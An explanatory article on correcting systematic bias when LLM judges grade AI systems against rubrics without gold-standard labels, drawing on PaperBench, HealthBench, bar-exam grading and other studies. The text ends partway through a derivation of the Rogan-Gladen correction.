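# Correcting systematic bias in rubric-based grading of AI systems when there is no gold standard

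## What a rubric score is and how it goes wrong

A rubric is a written set of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a piece of work. Teachers have long marked essays this way, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use rubrics for work that has no answer key, such as medical advice, legal analysis or research code. The grader may be a person, a test program or a large language model (LLM), which is then called an LLM judge. All three make mistakes. Some mistakes cancel out over many grades, but others shift the scores in one direction. Those are hard to correct when there are no error-free grades to compare with.

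### From criteria to a number

In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that a rubric should put its criteria into words, organise them explicitly, and split them into separate units that different graders can check with the same result. Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the assessment. With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one overall judgement. With an analytic rubric, the grader scores each of several dimensions, and with an atomic rubric, the grader answers a series of yes-or-no questions.

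*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives a small example of a rubric that checks each fact separately. The question is how a refrigerator moves heat out of its interior, and the rubric lists ten facts that a full answer would contain. One answer contains five of them, so its correct score is 5. The judge, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, gave it 6 because it credited the answer with an expansion valve that the answer never mentions. The judge's other nine verdicts were right.

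Here the total is a plain count. Many rubrics weight their criteria, so that a warning about a dangerous drug interaction earns more than a polite tone, and some subtract points for errors. The usual total is a weighted sum, which treats each criterion as a separate contribution even though criteria often depend on each other. "Gives the right dose" means little unless the answer has also named the right drug, and a judge that ignores the dependency can give credit for both. Chen and colleagues describe this problem, along with a trade-off in how finely to divide the grading. Yes-or-no items avoid disputes over whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4, but on tasks where completeness matters, a single overall judgement guided by a detailed rubric can catch omissions that item-by-item checking misses. Bad criteria can do harm even when the judge applies them correctly. In one experiment in the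 survey, carelessly generated rubrics cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge from 55.6% to 42.9%.

Language models do much of the grading because it requires so many verdicts. HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, has 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 dialogues. Applying each criterion once to the answers of ten models takes nearly half a million verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 LLM judges in five weeks, and no panel of physicians could do that as quickly or as cheaply.

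### Random error and systematic bias

Systematic bias is error that shifts scores in a consistent direction, however many items the grader marks. Suppose that 1,000 answers each deserve 60 points out of 100, and a grader gives every answer 5 points too many, on top of a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average grade will be close to 65. If the random errors are independent, the random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of grades, here from 10 points to about 0.3, but the extra 5 points do not shrink. After ten grades, the 95% margin around the average is about 6 points either way, which is usually wide enough to include the true 60. After 1,000 grades, the margin is about 0.6 points, and 60 is far outside it.

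Repeating a grading measures only the first kind of error. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same task, though this rate is probably higher than in ordinary use because the answer pairs were deliberately close in quality. A majority vote over 11 runs was enough to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability. More importantly, the 50-run majority is only the judge's most frequent verdict, which can itself be biased. One of the two models favoured the first answer presented in 21 of the 29 tasks, and more runs of the same kind would only confirm that preference.

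*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found the same split on a larger scale. Twelve LLM judges each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on the 0–1,000 scale of ENEM, the national secondary-school examination. Each judge needed only one or two runs to meet the study's standard of self-consistency. But Sunkavalli writes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate", meaning that more runs make a judge's scores more precise without bringing them closer to the human scores.

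### Two error models

Two rates describe a pass-or-fail grader. Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable work that it passes, and specificity is the share of truly unacceptable work that it fails. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use these rates to derive the expected pass rate, which includes both acceptable work that the grader rightly passes and unacceptable work that it wrongly passes.

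expected judged pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms gives the more useful form:

expected judged pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Lee and colleagues take a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. The equation becomes 0.6 × true rate + 0.3, with these results:

| True pass rate | Expected judged pass rate | Error in points |
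|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 |
| 25% | 45% | +20 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

The judge overrates every model whose true rate is below 75% and underrates every model above it. At exactly 75%, the two kinds of mistake cancel out, because the judge wrongly passes 30% of the bad quarter and wrongly fails 10% of the good three-quarters, each of which is 7.5% of all answers. So whether this judge is lenient or strict depends on the model it is grading. The judge also understates improvement, so if a model's true rate rises from 50% to 90%, its measured rate rises only from 60% to 84%, or 24 points instead of 40.

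Anyone who has measured both rates can solve the equation for the true rate. But this assumes that the rates are the same for every system under test. Suppose two systems both truly pass half the time, but the second one's bad answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6 on its work. The judge will report 60% for the first and 65% for the second, and the difference is entirely due to grading error.

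The equation can be applied to the error rates measured on Zhu's checklists. Across the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge accepted 10.4% of the facts that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so its specificity was 0.896 and its sensitivity 0.999. The average answer contained 5.51 of the ten facts, and the equation gives an expected score of 5.97. The difference of 0.46 necessarily matches the leniency Zhu measured, because the rates come from the same verdicts. False acceptances and false rejections would cancel only if about 99% of the facts were present, so this judge would overrate practically any set of answers.

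For continuous scores the corresponding model is a straight line:

score = slope × true quality + offset + noise

The offset adds the same amount to every score. A slope below 1 narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad work, and a slope above 1 widens it. The pass-or-fail equation has the same form, with sensitivity + specificity − 1 as its slope and 1 − specificity as its offset.

Slope errors matter most when somebody wants to know how large an improvement is. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of code samples. Each pair contained the raw output of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from machine code, and a version that an LLM had tidied. Both graders preferred the tidied code in at least 18 of the pairs, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.77. Yet the judge's gap between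 raw and tidied code was 2.8 times the human's. They cannot both be right about the size of the improvement, though one rater and 20 pairs are not enough to establish which is off. A ranking would have hidden this disagreement.

### Gold standards, imperfect references and no reference

A gold standard is a grade that the evaluator treats as free of error. Zhu assembled the answers from sentences and knew from the start which ones each answer contained, which is close to a real gold standard. Lee and colleagues assume a gold standard by treating human judgement as the truth and supposing that the humans agree or that some fixed procedure settles their disputes.

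Most human grades are better described as reference grades, meaning grades from an independent source that may contain errors. When the human rater in the decompiler study scored four pairs a second time, the scores matched exactly in only a quarter of cases. On the English-language school essays in ASAP, a public collection that Sunkavalli also used, two trained raters' scores correlated at between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the essay task. This is why *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the reliability of a single human reviewer and treats it as the ceiling for any judge. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) criticizes the habit of checking judges against fixed labels that nobody has checked, and the criticism seems fair. In the remaining cases there is no reference grade, because experts are too expensive or the work is too new for anyone to have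 graded it.

Random error in the reference scores can make a fair judge look biased. Sunkavalli grouped the Brazilian essays by their human scores and found that the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the humans and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Noise in the human scores could produce some of this apparently severe slope error, because the weakest fifth includes essays that got a low mark by bad luck, and almost any other rater would mark those higher. The strongest fifth has the reverse problem. To remove this effect, Sunkavalli turned to ASAP, grouped the essays by one rater's score and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still squeezed scores toward the middle on two of the four essay tasks, but the effect vanished on one and reversed on the other.

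Systematic error in a reference is worse because it passes into the correction. If human reviewers score 3 points too high and a judge scores 5 points too high, comparing them will show a bias of 2 points. Subtracting those 2 points leaves the judge's scores 3 points too high, though they now agree with the reviewers' scores on average.

### Why agreement among graders cannot fix the level

Graders can agree with each other, repeat their scores exactly and rank answers correctly, and still be biased. For example, if three answers deserve 40, 55 and 70 points, three graders might each give them 55, 70 and 85 every time. Every score is then 15 points too high, and with a pass mark of 60, two answers pass when only one should.

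From the scores alone, we cannot detect a bias that all the graders share. The same scores fit generous graders and work worth 40, 55 and 70, or fair graders and work worth 55, 70 and 85. In the straight-line model with a slope of 1, adding any amount to the true quality of every answer and subtracting it from every grader's offset leaves every score unchanged, so any statistic computed from the scores alone is the same under both accounts. Statisticians call a quantity identified when the data and the stated assumptions fix it to a single value. Here the overall level of quality is not identified, but differences between graders are. If one of the three were 10 points harsher than the others, we could detect that from the scores.

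The older terms for this are reliability and validity. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement across repetitions or graders. Validity is whether it measures what its users take it to measure. Norman and colleagues found that the verdicts of Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, were much more reliable than valid. Their reliability across repetitions was above 0.95, but when the researchers showed the model each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each position 50% of the time.

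Sunkavalli's judges come close to showing the invisible shift in practice. Their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so by that measure they look interchangeable. But on the same essays, their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below. Correlation does not change when every score shifts by the same amount. Weighted kappa, an agreement measure that corrects for chance and penalises large misses more heavily, does change, but it does not show the shift's size or direction. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, at 30 points above the humans, scored 0.38 on it, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 127 below, scored 0.36. Mean absolute error against human grades, which *BenGER* includes for this reason, would at least show how far off a judge's scores are, though only relative to those humans.

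Raw agreement is weaker still. If two safety judges each label 95% of answers "safe" at random, they will agree on about 90.5% of them, even though their labels carry no information about the answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) documents real judges whose raw agreement is high because one label dominates.

Adding judges from different companies is a common response. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of vague questions put to vision-language models, cites agreement among four LLM judges (a coefficient of 0.867, where 1 is perfect) as evidence that its evaluation is credible. The study also compared its main judge with people, which is a more relevant check, and some of the disagreements came from excessive leniency. Judges that learned from similar data can share such a fault, in which case adding more of them would not reduce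 their agreement. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of how verbose an answer was correlated with its raw length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies a standard correction for correlated errors to LLM judges. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ counts as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two. But measuring that correlation requires trusted labels to show which verdicts were errors. The correlation also leaves out each judge's average error, so this calculation too misses any shift that the judges share.

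Statistics from a single judge do no better. Zhu computed KR-20, a classical measure of how consistent a test's items are with one another, and got 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at its measured 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality, so it reflects the set of answers as much as the grader.

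Most evaluations are meant to rank systems, and a bias that shifts every system's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) finds that human and LLM scores often keep the same order when their levels differ. But a pass mark or a safety threshold depends on the level, and the shift may differ between systems, in which case even the comparison is wrong. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports simulations in which the risk of declaring a false difference between conditions was highest, for many agreement measures, when judge and humans were in "almost perfect" agreement. A plausible reason is that once the noise is small, even a slight bias towards one side is statistically significant.

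Something outside the scores has to set their level. One option is a calibration set, whose items carry both the judge's score and a reference grade. Another is to use anchors, which are items of known or agreed quality that graders score along with the rest. The level can also come from an assumption that can't be tested using the scores, such as that the average grader is fair, or from an outcome in the world, such as whether a repaired program runs.

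The amount of outside information needed depends on the error model. Without noise, one anchor of known quality would fix an offset, and two of different quality would fix an offset and a slope. Noise raises the number, but in Sunkavalli's data 10 human-scored essays gave most of the improvement that 100 did. The judges' root mean square error was 191 points before any correction. Adjusting each judge's scores by their average difference from the human scores reduced it to 167 points with 10 essays and 160 with 100. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which shifting the scale can't remove.

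## PaperBench and HealthBench: checking a rubric judge against experts

In 2025 OpenAI released two rubric benchmarks, PaperBench for research code and HealthBench for medical conversation, each with expert grades for checking the LLM judge. Few evaluations have so many reference grades, but the usual measure of agreement can miss a bias completely, and the experts often disagree with each other.

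### How PaperBench scores a replication

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measures whether an AI agent can replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch. It uses 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent gets the paper but not the rubric or the authors' code. It has to write its own program and a script that reruns the experiments, and the evaluators run that script on a fresh machine before grading.

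Each rubric is a tree. The root covers the paper's core contributions as a whole, the branches cover individual contributions, and each leaf is one pass-or-fail criterion that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. Some leaves concern whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors.

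Every leaf and branch has a weight for its importance relative to its siblings. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the root's score is the Replication Score.

Grading one attempt by hand can take an expert tens of hours, so an LLM judge does it. For each leaf criterion in the rubric, the judge reads the paper, the rubric and the submission, then gives a pass or a fail. Most submissions are too long to read in full, so the judge first ranks the files by relevance and keeps the top ten. If the evidence for a criterion is in a file that was left out, the judge will probably fail that criterion.

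To test the judge, Starace and colleagues built a second benchmark, JudgeEval. They took partial replications of five papers, some made from scratch and some by modifying the original authors' code, and graded every leaf by hand. They treated these human grades as ground truth and ran several models as judges on the same leaves.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
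| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | $830 |

People usually cite o3-mini's F1 of 0.83. OpenAI's o1 did slightly better but cost more than twelve times as much, so PaperBench used o3-mini for its main results.

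### What an F1 of 0.83 means

Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the experts also passed. Recall is the share of the experts' passes that the judge also passed, which makes it another name for sensitivity. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of criteria that both the judge and the experts pass, FP the number that only the judge passes, and FN the number that only the experts pass. When precision and recall are both 0.83, 17% of the judge's passes are wrong, and the judge misses 17% of the criteria that the experts pass.

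F1 counts false passes and false fails equally, so it cannot show which is more common. Suppose the experts pass 60 of 100 criteria, and two hypothetical judges grade the same 100.

| Lenient judge | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 55 | 17 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 23 |

| Strict judge | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 45 | 3 |
| Judge fails | 15 | 37 |

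The lenient judge's F1 is 110/132 and the strict judge's is 90/108, both 0.83. Yet the lenient judge passes 72 criteria and the strict one 48. If all criteria had equal weight, the same submission would score 72% with one judge and 48% with the other, when it should score 60%.

Precision and recall show the direction of a judge's bias when an evaluator reports them separately. Recall divided by precision equals the number of criteria the judge passes divided by the number the experts pass, which is 1.2 for the lenient judge and 0.8 for the strict one. On JudgeEval, the ratio is 1 for o3-mini, which suggests no overall lean, and about 0.89 for o1-mini, which suggests strictness. But the published figures are averages over papers, so leniency on one paper can cancel strictness on another. If they also average over the pass and fail labels, as "macro" averages often do, the ratio doesn't show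 the direction of the bias.

The judge's error rate also depends on the quality of the submission. If the o3-mini judge wrongly passed 17% of failing criteria on every submission, an agent that achieved nothing would still score about 17%. In the main experiment, GPT-4o scored 4.1% and o3-mini, working as an agent, scored 2.6%, so the judge must have wrongly passed far fewer than 17% of failing criteria on weak submissions. One reason is that a submission without a rerun script automatically fails every criterion about execution and results. Missing code is also probably easier to spot than subtly wrong code, and the JudgeEval submissions, some of which began as the authors' own programs, may contain more subtle errors. This dependence is a problem for anyone who wants to use JudgeEval's error rates to correct new agents' scores statistically.

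### From single criteria to the final score

F1 on the leaves counts every leaf equally, but the Replication Score does not. Suppose a small, invented rubric has 16 leaves in three branches, with equal weights within each branch. The judge's passes are all correct except the one under "main result".

| Branch | Share of score | Leaves | Experts pass | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method code | 40% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
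| Main result | 40% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Side experiments | 20% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Final score | | 16 | 42% | 58% |

The judge makes three mistakes. It wrongly fails two side experiments worth 2 points each and wrongly passes one main result worth 20. It passes 8 leaves where the experts pass 9, so it is slightly strict by count, but its final score is 16 points too high. Its F1 is 0.82, almost the same as o3-mini's.

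Real PaperBench rubrics have hundreds of leaves, so a single mistake rarely changes the score by 20 points. A type of mistake that recurs in heavily weighted branches is more dangerous, because adding leaves does not average it out. Comparing the judge's Replication Score with the experts' score for each submission would be more useful, although five papers would give only a rough estimate of the average difference.

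In PaperBench's main experiment, published in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 21.0%, followed by o1 at 13.2%, while the other models stayed below 10%. A different agent program, which stopped models from finishing early, raised o1's score to 24.4% and lowered Claude's to 16.1%. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people who had or were studying for a machine-learning PhD reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The published error margins, such as 0.8 points for Claude, cover variation between runs but not any bias in the judge.

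Those agents and the judge are several model generations old. Starace and colleagues expected better judges to replace it and make the scores more reliable. But a better judge also changes the scale, so scores from o3-mini in 2025 and a 2026 model are comparable only if somebody has graded the same submissions with both.

### HealthBench and its physicians

HealthBench's rubrics are flatter, with a separate list of criteria for each conversation. The median list has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark. Some criteria are specific to one conversation, and others are generic and recur across many. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

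To validate that judge, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one answer, and two physicians judged most cases. The cases involve only 34 of the generic criteria, so this comparison did not test the judge on the thousands of specific ones.

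The physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases and agreed in 77.5%. Because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If we treat every case as having two physicians, the HealthBench figures give a kappa of about 0.36.

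GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", so a judge can't score well by marking everything as met. In OpenAI's own analysis, agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between GPT-4.1 and the physicians and among the physicians themselves. The judge may still be worse than a physician, because macro F1 can also hide the direction of error. When half of the criteria are truly met, a lenient judge and a strict judge have the same macro F1 if their false-positive and false-negative rates are swapped.

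Differences in overall strictness explained little of the physicians' disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in the labels and the criterion explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% explained by neither. When they removed the votes of seven unusually lenient or strict physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Models of examiner strictness would therefore have little to correct here. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

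LLM judges differ much more in strictness than physicians do. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares five judges with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench items. OpenAI's gpt-5 marked criteria as met almost 19 points less often than the physicians did, while the largest open models marked them as met more often than the physicians did. Borgohain and Mariathas's estimate of the variance due to physicians implies that physicians' strictness has a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. By that measure, gpt-5 is almost three standard deviations stricter than the average physician, although the two figures come from different samples.

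Overall agreement did not reveal how lenient the open models were, since a judge that always marks "met" is right most of the time on these items. When the researchers calculated agreement separately for the items that physicians had marked as met and as not met, the lenient judges were almost perfect on the first group and poor on the second. The researchers chose gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that was slightly strict but balanced across the two groups, and reported the direction of its bias along with the scores. Reporting the direction of bias seems like a good minimum standard, and it requires no more data than an F1 score does.

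Evaluators in 2026 still use HealthBench, though not always with its original judge. Changing the judge can change the scores. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported some variation, which it attributed to having tuned the prompts and the benchmark to GPT-4.1. *Health-SCORE* (2026), however, has GPT-4.1 and o3 grade the same GPT-5 answers, and their scores are within one point on a 100-point scale for each of five dimensions. But both judges come from OpenAI, and their agreement does not show that the scores are at the right level.

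The wording of the criteria also affects how much the choice of judge matters. *When Rubrics Fail* finds that judges agree far more on HealthBench criteria written for a single question than on generic ones. GPT-4.1's results on the generic criteria may therefore understate how well it handles the rest of the benchmark. But a specific criterion only catches mistakes that its author anticipated. If an answer includes a made-up drug interaction that no criterion covers, even a perfect judge will not deduct points.

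### Errors that several judges share

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often different judges make the same mistakes. They compared recent LLM judges with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The main LLM judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' faster and cheaper ranges.

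On a sample from HealthBench, the three LLM judges matched the physicians' majority verdict 70.4% to 79.6% of the time, and the decision models did about as well. Rao and Callison-Burch then picked out the verdicts on which the Decider was most confident but wrong. The LLM judges made the same mistake in 44.4% of their verdicts on those items. If the errors had been independent, the expected share would have been 24.8%, the rate at which these judges made that mistake on other answers with the same criterion and physician label.

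A second opinion corrected more than half of the Decider's confident errors on HealthBench, but independent judges would have corrected about three-quarters. Errors overlapped more on seven other test sets, which mostly use graded scales instead of yes-or-no criteria. There, the LLM judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with an expected 50.3%. Using each company's more expensive model only reduced this to 94.8%. Correlated errors like these are the main obstacle to estimating error rates from a panel of judges.

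Some shared errors may not be the judges' fault, because the physicians' majority verdict was treated as the truth and the physicians were sometimes split. If several judges side with the minority, they may share a blind spot, or the minority may have been right. Split votes cannot explain all of the overlap, though, because on the graded test sets the judges also shared errors on items where every human rater agreed.

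### When more than one grade is defensible

Sometimes a criterion is vague enough that two careful raters can give different grades and both be right. This is called rating indeterminacy. Unlike an ordinary mistake, it would remain even with more care or better training. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of validating judges fails in such cases, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (later retitled *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*).

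In the usual procedure, each rater chooses one label per item, the evaluator combines these into a single gold label, and then selects the judge that agrees with the most gold labels. Guerdan and colleagues call the first step forced choice. They contrast it with a response set, where each rater marks every label that seems reasonable. If 30% of raters label a comment "toxic" under forced choice, those raters may be sure that it is toxic and the others sure that it isn't, or all of them may think both labels are reasonable and 30% happened to choose "toxic". The forced labels are the same in both cases, so the evaluator can't tell from them what the raters think.

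Guerdan and colleagues write the relationship for each item as a product:

forced-choice labels = F × E × θ

Here θ is the distribution of response sets that raters would give if they were careful, E describes careless errors, and F describes how raters choose one label from their set. We can recover θ from the labels only if we also know E and F. The model assumes that E and F are the same for all raters, which is a strong simplification, since a cautious rater may label every doubtful case "toxic" while a relaxed rater does the opposite.

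Forced choice can select the wrong judge, as an invented example shows. Of 100 comments, 40 are clearly toxic, 30 are clearly harmless, and every rater finds both labels reasonable for the other 30. When they have to choose, all the raters call those 30 "not toxic". Judge A does the same but gets five of the clear comments wrong. Judge B gets every clear comment right but calls the 30 doubtful ones "toxic". Judge A is selected because it agrees with 95% of the gold labels, while judge B agrees with only 70%.

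Suppose the website wants to remove any comment that at least half of the raters could reasonably call toxic. It should then remove all 30 doubtful comments. Judge B makes the right decision on all 100 comments, and judge A on only 65. The validation rewarded A for settling doubtful cases the way the raters happened to, which has nothing to do with the website's policy.

Guerdan and colleagues tested for this effect by having five commercial LLMs rate toxicity in Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments. The judge selected with common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for indeterminacy. This is the largest loss they report, and disagreement is common in toxicity ratings. The loss should be much smaller for criteria such as "the script ran without an error".

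Their remedy is to collect response sets, in which the human raters and the judge each mark every label they find reasonable, and to keep the spread of opinion instead of reducing it to one label. The evaluator then selects the judge whose ratings lead to the same decisions as the raters' would. On a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option can serve the same purpose if raters are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Either way, somebody still has to decide how many raters must find a label reasonable before it counts, which is a policy question. Evaluators also need new ratings, because existing collections almost always contain forced choices. HealthBench's physicians, for example, could only choose "met" or "not met". Such labels don't show when a rater found both answers reasonable, which also weakens statistical corrections that treat them as the truth.

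### One bar-exam answer, six grades

In the Thai bar examination, the indeterminacy comes from a gap in the rubric. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three qualified examiners and a panel of LLM judges the same 15 answers to grade, with the same official grading rules and model answers. The rules combine the correctness of the conclusion with the quality of the reasoning. A correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 points out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, and 7 or 8 if it is good.

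One answer reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but never cited the section of the law that decides the point. The grading rules do not cover that omission. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave 1 point, while the other two considered it good and gave 7 and 8. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro each gave 5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 6. All three models mentioned the missing section in their explanations and differed from the examiners only in how much weight they gave it.

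None of the three examiners gave a grade near their average of 5.3. The LLM judges would look excellent if compared with that average, but they put the answer in a middle category, "acceptable" reasoning, that no examiner had chosen.

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters and can account for how far apart their scores are. Alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three LLM judges. Almost all of the difference came from this answer and two others with the same omission. Without those three answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. The models agreed with each other more than the examiners did, mainly because the models filled a gap in the rules in roughly the same way and the examiners did not.

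Adding a constant to the first examiner's scores to correct for strictness would not resolve the disagreement either, because the gap between that examiner and the others varies too much. On the other 12 answers it was less than one point, with the first examiner averaging 5.5 and the others 6.3 and 6.1. On the three disputed answers it was more than five points, with averages of 1.3, 6.7 and 7.2.

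Akarajaradwong and colleagues then tried 26 LLM judges of many sizes from many companies. None consistently graded the disputed answers as the strict examiner had, and 22 gave average scores in or near the range of the two generous examiners. The study defines "near" loosely, counting any average from 5 to 8, while the generous examiners' scores ran from 6 to 8. The study also had only one strict examiner, and all three disputed answers respond to the same question, so it is not clear how common the strict reading is among Thai examiners. Still, an evaluator who selects the judge with the highest human agreement will almost inevitably get one that follows the majority on these answers. A better solution is for the examining body to decide how many points to deduct for the missing citation and to write that into the rules.

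### Five ways to build an autograder

Once the criteria are clear, an evaluator still has to decide how to present them to the model. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, compares five designs for an autograder, its term for an LLM that scores single answers on a numerical scale. In the simplest design, the autograder gets the whole rubric in one prompt and returns a score. The second adds an earlier prompt to have an LLM rewrite the rubric in more detail. The third checks a list of required items one at a time and adds up the results. The fourth breaks the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, and the fifth uses a program called DSPy to search for a better prompt.

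The researchers tested these designs on school essays, answers to biology questions, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. Experts had already graded all of them. The measure was mean absolute error, the average distance from the expert score, as a percentage of the scale. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Design | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
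|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| List of items | – | 14.4 | 8.6 | – |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 13.6 | – | – | 23.5 |
| DSPy | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |

The single rubric was best or close to best everywhere, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. Their headline result is that it reduces error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to older or smaller autograders that used the same simple design, not relative to the four alternatives. The largest reductions are relative to Prometheus, a grading model built on a much older base model.

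Some of the poor results for the complex designs may be due to one bad prompt more than to the designs themselves. On the DNA orders, four of the five models had the same 18.8% error with DSPy, as we would expect if they all gave every attempt the same score. The researchers also tuned the DSPy and sub-criteria designs on artificial examples, and they suspect that the prompts fitted those examples too closely.

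PaperBench still has good reason to grade one leaf at a time despite these results, because nobody could fit hundreds of criteria and a whole code repository into a simple prompt and expect a reliable total. On the biology questions, which had up to 22 required items, checking items separately cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the smaller models, from 26.3% to 15.5%. It made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o slightly worse, though the margins of error overlap. The models were old by the time the report appeared, and none was a reasoning model, so the designs could rank differently with current judges.

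The autograders did well against people without special training. On the essays, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than that of three administrative assistants, after adjusting for differences between graders. On the biology questions, its advantage over three research assistants was too small to be statistically significant. RAND estimates that the autograder cost less than a thousandth as much.

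Mean absolute error has the same limitation as F1, because an autograder that scores every essay half a point too high has the same error as one that scores every essay half a point too low. The reference scores can also be misleading. For the harmful requests, three people each rated the response 0 or 1, and the researchers added the ratings to make a scale from 0 to 3. They interpret a total of 1 or 2 as partial compliance, but it could equally mean that some raters thought the response complied fully and others thought it didn't comply at all.

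## Chatbot Arena: correcting a pass rate with measured error rates

Once experts have measured how often a judge is wrong, an evaluator can use those error rates to correct the judge's scores. The standard correction comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen showed in 1978 how to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that misses some cases and raises some false alarms. Lee and colleagues apply their formula to LLM judges and test it on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The Arena has no rubric, but a vote for or against an answer is a yes-or-no verdict, as is a verdict on a rubric criterion, so the same mathematics applies.

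### Solving for the true rate

The derivation starts from the first section's equation for a pass-or-fail judge:

judged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

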